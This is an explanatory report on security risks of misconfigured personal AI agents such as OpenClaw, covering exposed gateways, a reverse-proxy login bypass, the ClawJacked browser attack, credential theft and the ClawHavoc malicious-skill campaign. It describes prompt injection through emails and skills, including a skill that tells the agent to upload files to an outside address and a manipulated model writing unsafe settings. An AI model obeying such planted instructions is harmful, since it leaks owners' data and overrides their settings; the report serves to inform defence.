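# Security risks of misconfigured personal AI agents connected to user accounts

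## What is a modular personal AI agent, and what counts as misconfiguring one?

A personal AI agent is software that acts for one person through that person's own accounts, files and devices. While a chatbot can suggest a reply to an email, a personal agent can also open the mailbox and send the reply. Its core is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model can't send anything on its own, so other software holds the credentials, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and feeds back the results until the job is done. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

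Most of these agents are modular. The model, the messaging app, the links to outside accounts and the add-ons often come from different suppliers. The owner, or whoever chose the defaults, usually decides how they fit together and what each may do. Depending on those settings, the same software can have access to a single folder of notes or to an entire mailbox and laptop.

### The products

Much of the published security research concerns OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computer or a rented server. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. According to the Russian security magazine Xakep, Anthropic threatened to sue because the name resembled that of its model Claude, so Steinberger renamed it Moltbot and, a few days later, OpenClaw. In February 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, whose chief executive,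 Sam Altman, said that OpenClaw would move to a separate foundation and stay open source. Pirch and colleagues counted more than 360,000 stars for the project on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2026. A star is a bookmark that users add with one click, so the figure is a better measure of interest than of installations.

The large companies sell a more closed version of the same idea, in which the agent runs on a computer in the company's cloud. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer) for each user. Muse launched in Britain in November, according to RTTNews' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK* (2026). Figures for Muse's use vary with what is counted. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports an estimate by the analytics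 firm Sensor Tower of 10.2 million American downloads within 40 days. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that, a few weeks after launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. *Meta’s AI Success Comes With a Catch*, from Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, relays later figures from Meta that show over 10 million agents created in six weeks and about a quarter of those users active on a typical day.

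SpaceXAI, the SpaceX division formerly called xAI, built Grok Bot with the coding company Cursor, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk’s answer to Claude Cowork*. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) announced an early beta on 11 August, and it was still in early beta in September. Engadget's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot is in early beta* reports that a subscriber can create several bots, which share one cloud computer and sign in to services such as Gmail, LinkedIn and Salesforce.

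OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of its launch page, confirms that a dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plug-ins. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* reported that each user gets one dot at launch and can set rules for when it acts alone and when it must ask first.

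### The parts of an agent

OpenClaw is the easiest of these to analyze because its code is public. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) divides it into seven components. The division below is slightly different and is based on the settings an owner can change.

The gateway is the central program and runs all the time. It keeps connections open to messaging channels such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, checks who is writing, and links the model to everything else. It can also start work without anyone typing, either on a schedule or when another service sends a signal. The model is replaceable, and OpenClaw works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Unless the owner runs a model locally, whatever the model reads is sent to one of those companies.

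The agent acts through tools. A tool is a program with a fixed set of inputs, such as one that sends an email, searches the web or runs a command on the computer. Some tools reach the agent through a tool server, a program that offers them over a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A connector is an add-on that opens an outside account, such as a mailbox, a calendar or cloud storage. It normally uses an access token, a stored credential that lets software use the account without the password. Each token has a scope, the set of actions it allows. A mail token might allow only reading, or both reading and sending. The email provider enforces the scope on its own servers, so an agent can't send mail through a read-only token no matter what the model outputs. An agent that signs in through a browser, as Grok Bot can, may not have such a narrow limit, because a signed-in browser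 session usually allows most of what the person could do by hand.

A skill is an add-on consisting of written instructions for the model, often with scripts that the agent can run. According to Pirch and colleagues, the model selects which tools to call as it works, and the same skill can lead to different calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text, though people commonly mistake a skill for a fixed procedure. An owner who reads a skill carefully therefore still doesn't know exactly what the agent will do with it.

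The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied store their memory in ordinary text files, along with their name, manner and standing instructions, and the gateway copies the relevant parts into the model's input. The settings file is separate, though it may be stored nearby. In OpenClaw, it determines who may message the agent, which tools the agent may use, whether programs run in a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks) and when the owner has to confirm an action. An instruction in a memory file, such as "Never send mail without asking me", is part of the text the model reads, and later text can override it. A setting that denies the send tool is more secure because code enforces it, whatever the model produces.

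### One request, step by step

One ordinary setup is an agent that can read and send mail, read files in cloud storage, browse the web, run programs and install skills. It runs through an OpenClaw gateway on its owner's laptop. It holds a mail token with scopes for reading and sending, and a storage token with a scope for reading.

The owner uses a messaging app to ask the agent to summarise that morning's email and answer the urgent messages. Pirch and colleagues trace a weather forecast request through this type of agent, and the email request goes through the same stages.

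1. The gateway receives the message, using a stored credential for the messaging app, and checks the sender. On OpenClaw's defaults most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, which the owner has to approve before the agent will respond. The model has seen nothing so far.
2. The gateway assembles the text for the model: standing instructions, relevant memory, descriptions of the available tools and skills, the earlier conversation and, finally, the owner's request. It sends all this to the model with a credential for the model provider. The owner may have written very little of it. Skill descriptions, for one, come from whoever wrote the skills.
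3. The model returns a structured request to read this morning's messages. The gateway checks its rules on tools. The connector presents the mail token, and the mail company checks that the token is valid and that its scope includes reading.
4. The messages come back and the gateway appends them to the text that the model already has. The sender check from step 1 plays no part here. Anyone who knows the owner's email address can put words in front of the model.
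5. The model picks out the urgent messages, writes the answers and requests the send tool for each. The gateway checks its tool rules again. If the owner has turned on approval prompts for sending, the agent stops and waits for a yes. The connector then presents the same mail token, and the mail company checks for the sending scope.
6. When the model signals that it has finished, or reaches a limit on the number of steps, the gateway delivers a summary to the messaging app. The owner may see only this summary. OpenClaw keeps the full transcript on disk.

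The sender check, the tool rules, the approval prompt and the token's scope can each block an action. Three of them don't check what prompted the model to send a message. For example, the mail company accepts a valid token with the right scope whether the instruction came from the owner or from a stranger's email. Only the approval prompt refers the decision to the owner, who can tell the difference if they read it.

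Permission to run programs can undercut the other limits. According to OpenClaw's guidance of May 2026, any process with access to the disk can read the session transcripts, and OpenClaw keeps several credentials in the same folder. A program that can open that folder may be able to get at the user's mail without the mail tool.

The hosted products place some checks elsewhere. Meta keeps credentials in storage that the model can't see, and runs a separate agent, Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Dots signs in with saved passwords without exposing them to the model, and when it works unprompted it can read but can't send messages or change anything, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. These descriptions come from the companies, not from outside tests.

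### Instructions and data in one stream

An ordinary mail program keeps its code separate from the messages it displays, so an email containing the words "delete everything" has no effect. A language model has no such separation. By step 4, the owner's request, the skill descriptions and forty emails from other people form one long sequence of text, and the model has to infer from labels and wording which parts to treat as instructions. It usually infers correctly, but this is learned behavior, and no rule in the software guarantees it.

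Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three related agents, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted text in this way. They compare this to computers before operating systems isolated programs from one another. They think a similar fix is feasible for agents, giving each tool call its own small context and labeling every piece of text with its source. None of the four agents deliberately did this at the time of the study.

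Prompt injection occurs when the model treats text in material the agent reads as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need to be able to message the agent, since the text can be in an email, a web page, a shared document or the output of a tool. The Korea Daily's *AI Personal Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Salt Security researchers used a single email to obtain Gmail and Google Drive credentials from a test account linked to another agent, Manus.

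OpenClaw controls who may trigger the agent separately from what text reaches the model, and an owner can easily miss the difference. An allowlist, a list of permitted senders with everyone else refused, determines who may trigger the agent. A different setting determines whether the model also receives quoted replies and earlier messages from people outside the list. According to the May 2026 guidance, it receives all of them by default. Other people's text can therefore reach the model before the agent opens its first email, even when the owner is the only permitted sender and may reasonably believe that the model receives only his words.

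### Whom OpenClaw trusts

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that its access rules assume one gateway serves one trusted operator, or one team whose members trust each other. In May 2026 the project described this as a single-user model, although it already accepted a company team sharing an agent for business only. The current wording treats the team and the single operator equally, and OpenClaw supports group chats within that trust boundary.

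Anyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. If the example agent joins a group chat and accepts requests from every member, any of them can ask it for the owner's mail. By default, an agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can also read the transcripts of every other session on the same gateway, including other people's. Anyone who can edit the settings folder counts as a trusted operator. OpenClaw offers named roles for teammates, but describes them as guardrails for collaboration and doesn't claim that they isolate users from each other. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines.

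OpenClaw advises users to work in the same order, deciding first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and finally limiting the damage on the assumption that someone can manipulate the model.

### What counts as misconfiguration

A misconfiguration is a combination of settings that gives the agent, or someone who can influence it, more power than the owner intends. Single settings are often harmless. An agent that answers anybody but has no tools can do little more than embarrass its owner, and giving an agent every tool may be reasonable if it answers only its owner. But if an agent has tools and answers anybody, strangers can operate the owner's accounts, which is why OpenClaw puts that pairing at the top of its list of things to fix.

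Whether a setting counts as a misconfiguration also depends on what the owner intended. Someone might want an agent to run programs without approval on a spare machine with no accounts on it, but the same setting on a family laptop may surprise its owner. Some cases are clearer because the settings themselves show that the agent isn't set up the way its owner believes. OpenClaw lists some of these under the label "misconfig", such as when an owner has filled in the details of a sandbox but left sandboxing switched off, or has chosen a minimal set of tools for all agents while a separate profile for one agent overrides it.

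Such settings arise in three ways. The owner may choose them, for instance by letting Muse send mail when it only needs to read it, or by opening an OpenClaw agent to a whole Slack workspace.

An agent may also be misconfigured by default. OpenClaw's *Security* calls its defaults conservative: on a regular installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, unknown senders get a pairing code, and groups need an allowlist. But it lists exceptions. Container images, ready-made packages for running the software on a server, listen on an exposed network address by default, and a few workplace channels trust every member of the workspace. OpenClaw's trust model adds that a single-operator setup intentionally runs programs on the host without approval prompts. Reports conflict on what the network default has been. Xakep reports that OpenClaw listened on all network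 interfaces by default, including the public internet, but the same article later describes the gateway as bound to the local machine. The container exception might explain some of the conflict, though the article doesn't make that connection.

Lastly, an attacker, a plug-in or the agent itself may change a safe setting. OpenClaw treats anyone who can edit the settings folder as a trusted operator, so a change made there has the same authority as one made by the owner.

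A software flaw differs from a misconfiguration in that the program fails to enforce its own rule, and the supplier has to repair it. Most of the faults that Meta employees reported in Muse before the British launch seem to be flaws of this kind, since The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) links them to a bug that Meta has since fixed. A misconfigured program follows its settings, so an update may not fix the problem. Pirch and colleagues count over 100 entries for OpenClaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities by May 2026, five of them critical. That count is a poor measure of misconfiguration, because OpenClaw normally closes a report without action if it shows only that injected text steered the model, with no bypass of a login, a rule or a sandbox. This is a defensible way to sort bug reports, but it means that if a stranger's email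 gets the example agent to forward private mail, and the settings allow forwarding, the project's records may show no vulnerability.

Pirch and colleagues concluded from their tests that running these agents securely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. That is a lot to expect of someone who wants help with email, so a misconfiguration isn't necessarily the owner's fault alone.

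A software flaw can lead to a misconfiguration when a missing check allows a bad setting to be saved. OSV's advisory *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes such a case. OpenClaw has a tool that lets the model change the gateway's settings, and a guard was supposed to block changes to the sensitive ones. The guard relied on a hand-maintained list that didn't keep up with new settings, so a manipulated model with access to the tool could have saved unsafe values for running commands, network behaviour or credential forwarding. The advisory presents this as a possible impact, not as an attack on a particular owner. The incomplete list was a flaw, and any unsafe value saved because of it would be a misconfiguration. Repairing the guard prevents further unsafe changes but doesn't by itself restore an owner's earlier settings.

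## How do outsiders gain direct access to a personal agent?

The simplest way to misuse someone else's agent is to connect to it and tell it what to do. With OpenClaw, an outsider can try this through the control interface, a web page where the owner chats with the agent and changes its settings, or by writing to the agent in a messaging app. Stolen credentials can make either attempt easier, and some can be used without going through the agent. Nearly all the published evidence concerns OpenClaw, because its owners run the gateway themselves. Muse, Grok Bot and Dots run in their companies' clouds, so their users don't choose a network address for the agent.

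### Settings that decide who can reach the agent

A program that listens for network connections on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, can be reached only by programs on the same computer. A program that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections from every network the computer belongs to, which on a rented server usually includes the public internet. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the agent's gateway listens on loopback by default on an ordinary computer. For owners who want to reach the agent from elsewhere, the safest setups in OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* keep the gateway on loopback and add an encrypted SSH tunnel or Tailscale, a service that joins a person's devices into a private network.

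Anyone who can reach the gateway should still need a token or password. As of October 2026, OpenClaw's setup program creates a token even for local use, and the gateway won't start on a non-local address without authentication. This token can't be limited to a narrow scope, as a mail token can. OpenClaw warns that anyone who presents it to the gateway's web interface gets the operator's full powers, even if the request specifies fewer.

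The owner also has to approve each new phone or browser once, a step called device pairing. The gateway skips this step for direct connections from the same computer, on the assumption that only the owner's programs can make them. In both main flaws that researchers reported in early 2026, an outsider's connection appeared to come from the same computer.

Messages sent to the agent through WhatsApp or Slack don't pass through the control interface, so different settings apply to them. Clawdbot's developers wrote in the project's early documentation that most failures were cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." For private messages, the owner can require pairing codes from unknown senders, use an allowlist, accept everybody or accept nobody. Clawdbot's documentation listed pairing as the default by 7 January 2026, a few weeks before the agent became famous.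 According to the third-party guide OpenClaw Playbook, an owner who wants to accept everybody must both select that mode and add a wildcard to the allowlist.

Group chats have their own allowlist, and approval in a private chat doesn't carry over to them. Owners can also require group members to mention the agent before it responds. This prevents accidental requests but doesn't verify who is asking, since any member can type the agent's name.

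When the owner approves someone through pairing, OpenClaw saves the approval in a separate credentials file and combines it with the allowlist in the settings. An owner who reads only the settings file may not see everyone who can message the agent. Several channels also have an option to recognise senders by name, which OpenClaw labels dangerous, presumably because names are easy to copy.

### The reverse-proxy error

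Many people who run a gateway on a server put a reverse proxy, such as nginx or Caddy, in front of it. The proxy receives connections from the internet and passes them to the gateway, often on the same machine. In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing firm Dvuln, reported that this arrangement could disable the gateway's login check.

1. A stranger connects to the proxy over the internet.
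2. The proxy opens a second connection to the gateway. If both run on the same computer, this second connection comes from the loopback address.
3. The proxy usually adds a header, a line of extra information that contains the stranger's real address. The gateway used this header only if the owner had listed the proxy as trusted, and the list was empty unless the owner had filled it in.
4. Without an entry in the list, the gateway took the proxy's address for the visitor's. It classed the stranger as local, which could let them in without authentication and approve their device automatically.

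An outsider didn't have to forge anything or guess a password to get in through an unconfigured reverse proxy. *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* (O'Reilly and Steinberger, 2026) changed the gateway on 26 January so that it no longer treats a connection as local if it carries a forwarding header from an unlisted proxy. If the owner has also turned authentication off, the gateway refuses the connection. This check would still have treated a proxy that added no such header as local. By October, the gateway also refused forwarded requests from an unlisted proxy on the same machine if the owner used a token or password.

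The same assumption caused security flaws in other parts of the program. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) covers a flaw in the component that receives messages from BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage. The component accepted anything from the loopback address without checking the password, so an outsider who could reach the proxy might have been able to send the agent fake messages. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* concerns a setup in which the proxy checks who the user is and passes the name along. Owners with a proxy on the same machine had to list the loopback address as trusted, which let any program on that machine supply a false name. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.5.18, about four months after O'Reilly's first repair. Neither advisory reports an attack on a particular owner.

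### What the open control panels revealed

O'Reilly found hundreds of Clawdbot control panels on the public internet. He said that eight of those he examined by hand had no authentication and let anyone run commands and read the configuration, according to an article by Connor Jones excerpted in *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026). The rest had varying levels of protection. HackingPassion reports over 1,800 panels, 47 of them with working authentication, but this account is second-hand and the total is hard to reconcile with O'Reilly's "hundreds".

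Krebs on Security (2026) reports O'Reilly's finding that an open panel exposed the agent's settings, every credential it uses, and its full conversation history on every connected platform, including attachments. For the example agent described earlier, the credentials would include the mail token with permission to send, so an intruder could write to the owner's contacts as the owner. The intruder could also hide messages from the owner or change the agent's replies before they appear, which would make the intrusion harder to notice.

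breached.company describes one exposed machine on which the owner had connected a Signal account. The link for pairing a new device with that account was in a file that any user of the machine could read, and anyone who opened the link on a phone could have joined the account. Signal's encryption protects messages on their way between devices, so it is no help against an extra device that the account accepts as its own.

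O'Reilly confirmed that the panels were open, but his account of impersonation and altered replies is a judgment about what an intruder could do with them. There is firmer evidence that attackers were looking for exposed gateways. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) describes a decoy that imitated a gateway on OpenClaw's usual port. The first probes arrived within minutes, and within hours attackers were sending requests written for the gateway's own protocol. These attacks were real, but the decoy was not connected to any owner's accounts.

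### How many gateways were exposed

In the last week of January, the scanning company Censys found that the number of gateways visible from the internet rose from around 1,000 to 21,639. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes the search behind the final figure, from 31 January. The search looked for web pages with either of the agent's first two names in the title, so it would have missed any control panel already using the name OpenClaw. Most of the panels it found still required a token.

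In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz, writing for the security-rating firm Bitsight, counted more than 30,000 instances from 27 January to 8 February. That total may include gateways whose owners took them offline before the period ended, whereas Censys gave a figure for one day.

The largest numbers come from SecurityScorecard, another rating firm, which published its results on a live dashboard. On 9 February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries. Rankiteo's *OpenClaw* gives 40,214 instances on the same addresses, so both figures describe the same results, and some addresses hosted several gateways. On 12 February, Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, put the total at more than 135,000.

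New users probably explain only part of the growth that SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* attributes to them. Constantinescu calls the 135,000 a sharp jump from counts that had appeared the same day, and tens of thousands of people are unlikely to have set up public gateways within hours. The 40,000 figure came from the first 24 hours of scanning, and the dashboard updated every 15 minutes after that, so some of the increase may be existing gateways that the scan had not yet found. The security vendor Penligent repeats a later claim of more than 220,000, also from the dashboard, without confirming it.

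By 31 March, Censys counted 63,070 exposed gateways, according to longform.social. That was almost triple Censys' January count, although Censys may have changed its search in the meantime. Longform.social describes the March figure as a fall of roughly 53 percent from the February peak, but the February figure came from SecurityScorecard. Exposure may well have peaked in February, but these figures can't establish that, and the March count is too old to show how many gateways are exposed now.

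All of these totals count reachable gateways, meaning that a scanner connected and recognised the response. A reachable gateway may still require a token, and most of those that Censys saw did. The best available count of gateways with no authentication at all is O'Reilly's eight. He didn't say how many he had examined by hand, so there is no way to calculate a percentage and apply it to the 135,000. Bitdefender also noted that many of the instances in O'Reilly's findings were properly secured.

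A gateway that requires a password can still be exploitable if it runs a version with a known flaw. SecurityScorecard classed 63 percent of the February deployments as exploitable and 12,812 as open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs of their choice on the machine. Its own article puts the vulnerable share at 35.4 percent, based on a dashboard reading from a different, unspecified time. Techzine reports that most of the instances ran versions older than the 29 January release, which fixed three serious flaws.

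SecurityScorecard appears to have judged exploitability by version number, in which case its percentages would measure missed updates rather than successful break-ins. Some of the flaws also required action by the owner. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the attack on CVE-2026-25253 needed one click by the owner, so a stranger couldn't carry it out just by connecting. SecurityScorecard did link 549 exposed instances to earlier breaches, but this is a correlation, and the intruders may have got in some other way.

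### Whether the defaults were to blame

Evidence from late January and February indicates that ordinary OpenClaw installations listen only on the local machine by default. In the code that O'Reilly and Steinberger edited on 26 January, the security check assumes loopback when the owner hasn't set an address. Censys described the default as local on 31 January, and so did Oasis Security on 26 February, after examining the gateway closely. SecurityScorecard disagreed and blamed the product. According to Techzine and SiliconANGLE, it claimed that OpenClaw listens on all network interfaces unless the owner changes the setting.

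Containers are the documented exception. As of October, a gateway that detects it is running in a container and has no address set listens on 0.0.0.0. The standard container image doesn't open a port on the host machine, so whether the public can reach the gateway depends on how the owner runs the container. This exception may not explain SecurityScorecard's claim, because it may be newer than the claim. In a copy of the documentation from February, OpenClaw described the automatic setting that containers now use as one that prefers loopback.

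The third-party guide *Network Security* describes an emergency fallback from loopback to all interfaces, which may be another source of confusion. This fallback is unlikely to have exposed many people because, according to the guide, the gateway stops with an error if the loopback setting produces any other address.

So SecurityScorecard appears to have been wrong about the network address on ordinary installations, but OpenClaw still bears some of the blame because of a different default. Fogel and Cohen found that the gateway had authentication turned off by default until late January 2026. An owner who rented a server and put a proxy in front of the gateway, a normal setup, could end up with an open control panel without ever deciding to remove a password. The project has since closed this gap by creating a token during setup and preventing the gateway from starting without authentication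 on an address other machines can reach.

### Why listening only locally was not enough

A gateway on the loopback address doesn't show up in an internet scan, but a web browser on the same computer can still connect to it. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes how any website the owner visited could exploit this. The flaw became known as ClawJacked.

Browsers generally stop a page on one site from reading data from another, but they did not apply this restriction to WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so that both ends can send messages. The gateway communicates through WebSockets, so a malicious page could connect from the owner's browser to the owner's gateway. The connection looked like one from any other program on the same computer.

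The page still needed the password. The gateway limited wrong guesses but exempted local connections, whose failures it neither slowed nor logged. In the laboratory, the Oasis researchers made hundreds of guesses per second from a browser. After a correct guess, the gateway registered the page as a trusted device without asking the owner. The page then had administrator access, so it could give the agent orders, read its settings and logs, and list every device connected to it.

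The researchers carried out this whole sequence in a test, and the owner's screen showed no sign of it. They don't report any real victims. The attack depended on a guessable password. The gateway can instead use a long random token, which would be practically impossible to guess at that speed, so an owner who chose a memorable password was in much more danger than one who used a token.

OpenClaw rated the flaw as high severity and released a fix within 24 hours. Oasis gives the fixed version as 2026.2.25, while Paganini (2026), in *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft*, gives 2026.2.26. Anyone checking an old installation can require 2026.2.26 or later, which has the fix by either account.

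The gateway is still more lenient with local connections. As of October, it delays repeated wrong login guesses from the same computer but never locks that computer out, so that the owner's tools can always try to log in. It does limit guesses from web pages, with a separate lockout for each site. OpenClaw concedes that the delay won't stop an attacker who can already open many local connections at once. Direct local connections also still skip the owner's approval of a new device. This is convenient for someone alone on a laptop, but it gives malware on the laptop an advantage over an attacker on the internet.

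### Secrets stored on disk

Malware on the owner's computer may not need to connect to the gateway. Tenable, a security company, notes that OpenClaw, then called Moltbot, stored authentication tokens, user profiles and memories as plain text. Any program that can open those files can read their contents.

This makes the files a target for infostealers, common malware that copies saved passwords and other valuable files and sends them to a criminal. It's FOSS points to an article on InfoStealers, a site from the cybercrime-intelligence firm Hudson Rock, that explains how the agent stores its secrets and calls it a new primary target for such malware. An infostealer can take these secrets without being written for OpenClaw, since it only has to copy the right folder. Some infostealers have also arrived through the agent itself, installed by skills on the project's marketplace that posed as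 useful add-ons, according to Oasis Security.

A thief's next options depend on which secret they have. The gateway's token gives full control of the agent, but only to someone who can reach the gateway, so having the gateway listen on loopback still helps. A token for an outside account has no such protection. The thief can present the example agent's mail token directly to the mail company, which will accept it from anywhere unless the company has its own checks. The agent's allowlists and approval prompts don't apply, because the agent isn't involved.

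Stolen tokens keep working after the malware is deleted, until the owner replaces or revokes them. For the gateway's own token, OpenClaw's instructions are to generate a new one, update every device that uses it, and then confirm that the old one fails. The owner has to replace or revoke the tokens for each outside service separately.

### Moltbook's leaked keys

Sometimes the secret is stored on a computer that the owner doesn't control. Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026. According to Okta's *Agents run amok*, a user joins by downloading several instruction files for the agent, and Moltbook issues a key that identifies the agent on the site. Krebs on Security reports that Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents in less than a week. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, said that he wrote none of its code himself and left that to an AI.

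Someone compromised Moltbook's database, and agents' keys leaked. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* treats the leak as an established fact and explains that a stranger with a key can pose as its agent and use that position for prompt injection. Tenable doesn't describe any owner who lost mail or money this way.

A Moltbook key is much less powerful than the credentials in an open control panel, because it identifies an agent to Moltbook but doesn't by itself open the owner's mailbox or gateway. However, someone who steals the key can post as the agent, and an agent with access to a mailbox may read those posts. The key would have leaked even if the owner had kept the gateway on loopback, used a strong token and approved every sender, because Moltbook kept its own copy.

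## What can a plug-in do once it is installed?

An owner who has closed every direct route to the agent can still let an outsider in by installing the outsider's plug-in. Most of the evidence concerns skills, which are plug-ins made of written instructions. Much of it comes from ClawHub, the public registry where OpenClaw users share skills. Researchers have examined ClawHub far more closely than the hosted products because anyone can download and read its skills.

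### How an agent uses a skill

A skill is a folder that contains a file called SKILL.md. The file opens with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents, but most skills are text only. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, found scripts in 11.5 percent of the 31,132 skills they examined.

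The agent loads a skill in stages. At first the model receives only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. When a request matches a description, the agent adds that skill's full instructions to the model's input, and it runs the skill's scripts only if the task calls for them. This keeps the input short, but it also gives the publisher, who writes the description, some influence over when the agent uses the skill. If the example agent has a skill described as an email summariser, the owner's usual morning request will probably load it.

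An attacker can put the harmful part of a plug-in in a script or in the instructions. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, illustrate the second method with a skill that summarises spreadsheets. Its last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. The skill contains no code, and the agent steals the file using its ordinary tools.

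An installed skill acts with the agent's privileges. According to the security company Snyk (2026), an OpenClaw skill can run commands, read and write files, use stored credentials, send messages through the owner's channels and leave text in the agent's memory for later sessions.

A phone app has less freedom than a skill. The phone's operating system gives each app its own storage and asks the owner before the app can use the contacts or the camera. A skill normally has no identity separate from the agent's. When the model follows a skill's instructions and calls the mail tool, the gateway receives a call from the agent, which already has permission.

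Few publishers list the permissions their skills need, and a list doesn't limit what a skill can do unless the agent enforces it. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) searched ClawHub's June 2026 listings for signs of twelve privileged capabilities, such as running commands or reading credentials. Only 450 of their 153,986 matches came from declared fields. The rest came from the wording of the skills, so an owner would have had to read a skill's whole file to find them.

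The owner's other limits, such as a read-only mail token or a blocked tool, still apply to a skill's instructions. Scripts are harder to contain because a script running outside a sandbox can open the computer's files directly, including stored credentials.

Liu and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what people approve and what a skill then does. They cite a test from December 2025 in which researchers at Cato CTRL built a skill advertised as a GIF maker. Once a user had approved it, the skill could download and run the MedusaLocker ransomware without asking again.

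### The ClawHavoc campaign

In early February 2026, the security company Koi published an audit of every skill then on ClawHub. Koi (2026) found that 341 of the 2,857 skills were malicious and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi wrote the report in the voice of Alex, an OpenClaw agent that the researcher Oren Yomtov used for the audit, but Yomtov checked every finding himself.

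Publishing a skill took almost no effort. According to The Hacker News (2026), anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could upload one, and Snyk adds that ClawHub required no security review. The ClawHavoc skills then worked in much the same way:

1. The attacker published a skill with professional-looking documentation and a useful purpose, such as summarising YouTube videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet.
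2. A section headed "Prerequisites" stated that the skill needed another program before it would work.
3. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, which automated virus scanners couldn't open. Mac users got a link to a page with a command to paste into the Terminal, the Mac's command window.
4. The program or command installed malware. On Windows it was a trojan that could record keystrokes. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions and personal documents.

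The most common disguise was a cryptocurrency tool, used by 111 skills. Another 29 had names similar to ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped it, and 28 posed as automatic updaters. Seventeen offered to connect the agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and other Google services, which would appeal to owners who want help with email.

The agent had to do very little for the false requirement to work. In a similar case involving a fake Google skill, Snyk points out that the user, not the agent, ran the harmful code. A sandbox around the agent wouldn't have protected an owner who pasted the command into their own Terminal. An agent with permission to run programs might have followed the instruction itself, without the owner seeing the page.

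The six malicious skills outside the main campaign made more use of what a skill can do after installation. Two could search Polymarket, a betting site, but also opened a backdoor whenever the agent ran a search. One posed as a weather tool, read the file where the agent stored its credentials and sent the contents to an outside address. The other three used their own false requirement, a fake login program.

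The registry clearly hosted malware, but the number of victims is uncertain. Another investigator, Paul McCarty, counted 386 malicious skills over the same days, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026) reports almost 7,000 downloads for the skills of the most popular account. McCarty's skills used a server address that also appears in Koi's findings, so his count and Koi's must overlap heavily and can't be added together. A download also doesn't prove an infection, because the victim still had to install the extra program. Download counts are also easy to fake. O'Reilly, who had reported the open control panels, inflated the count of a harmless demonstration skill with a backdoor, and many users then installed it.

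By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills out of more than 10,700 in the registry. This was more than double its earlier count, but the share had fallen from about 12 percent to under 8 percent because the registry had grown even faster.

### Why the audits disagree

Other researchers who examined skills around the same time published very different numbers. Snyk's main audit looked for all kinds of security flaws, while its *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) focused on skills that expose credentials. *ClawdPwned*, a study listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, checked ClawHub skills against the security organisation OWASP's standard list of risks for language-model software. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) was stricter, counting a skill as malicious only after its harmful behaviour had been confirmed.

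| Study | Sample | Method | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 skills, all of ClawHub, early February 2026 | Audit with the help of an agent; a researcher checked each finding | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk, main audit | 3,984 skills, all or nearly all from ClawHub, early February 2026 | Automated detectors, then human review of flagged skills | Any flaw; critical flaws; confirmed malicious skills | 1,467 (36.8%); 534 (13.4%); 76 (1.9%) |
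| Snyk, credential study | 3,984 skills from ClawHub, February 2026 | Automated scan | Instructions that expose credentials | 283 (7.1%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 public OpenClaw skills | Comparison with the OWASP list | Likely malicious skills | 49 (1.9%) |
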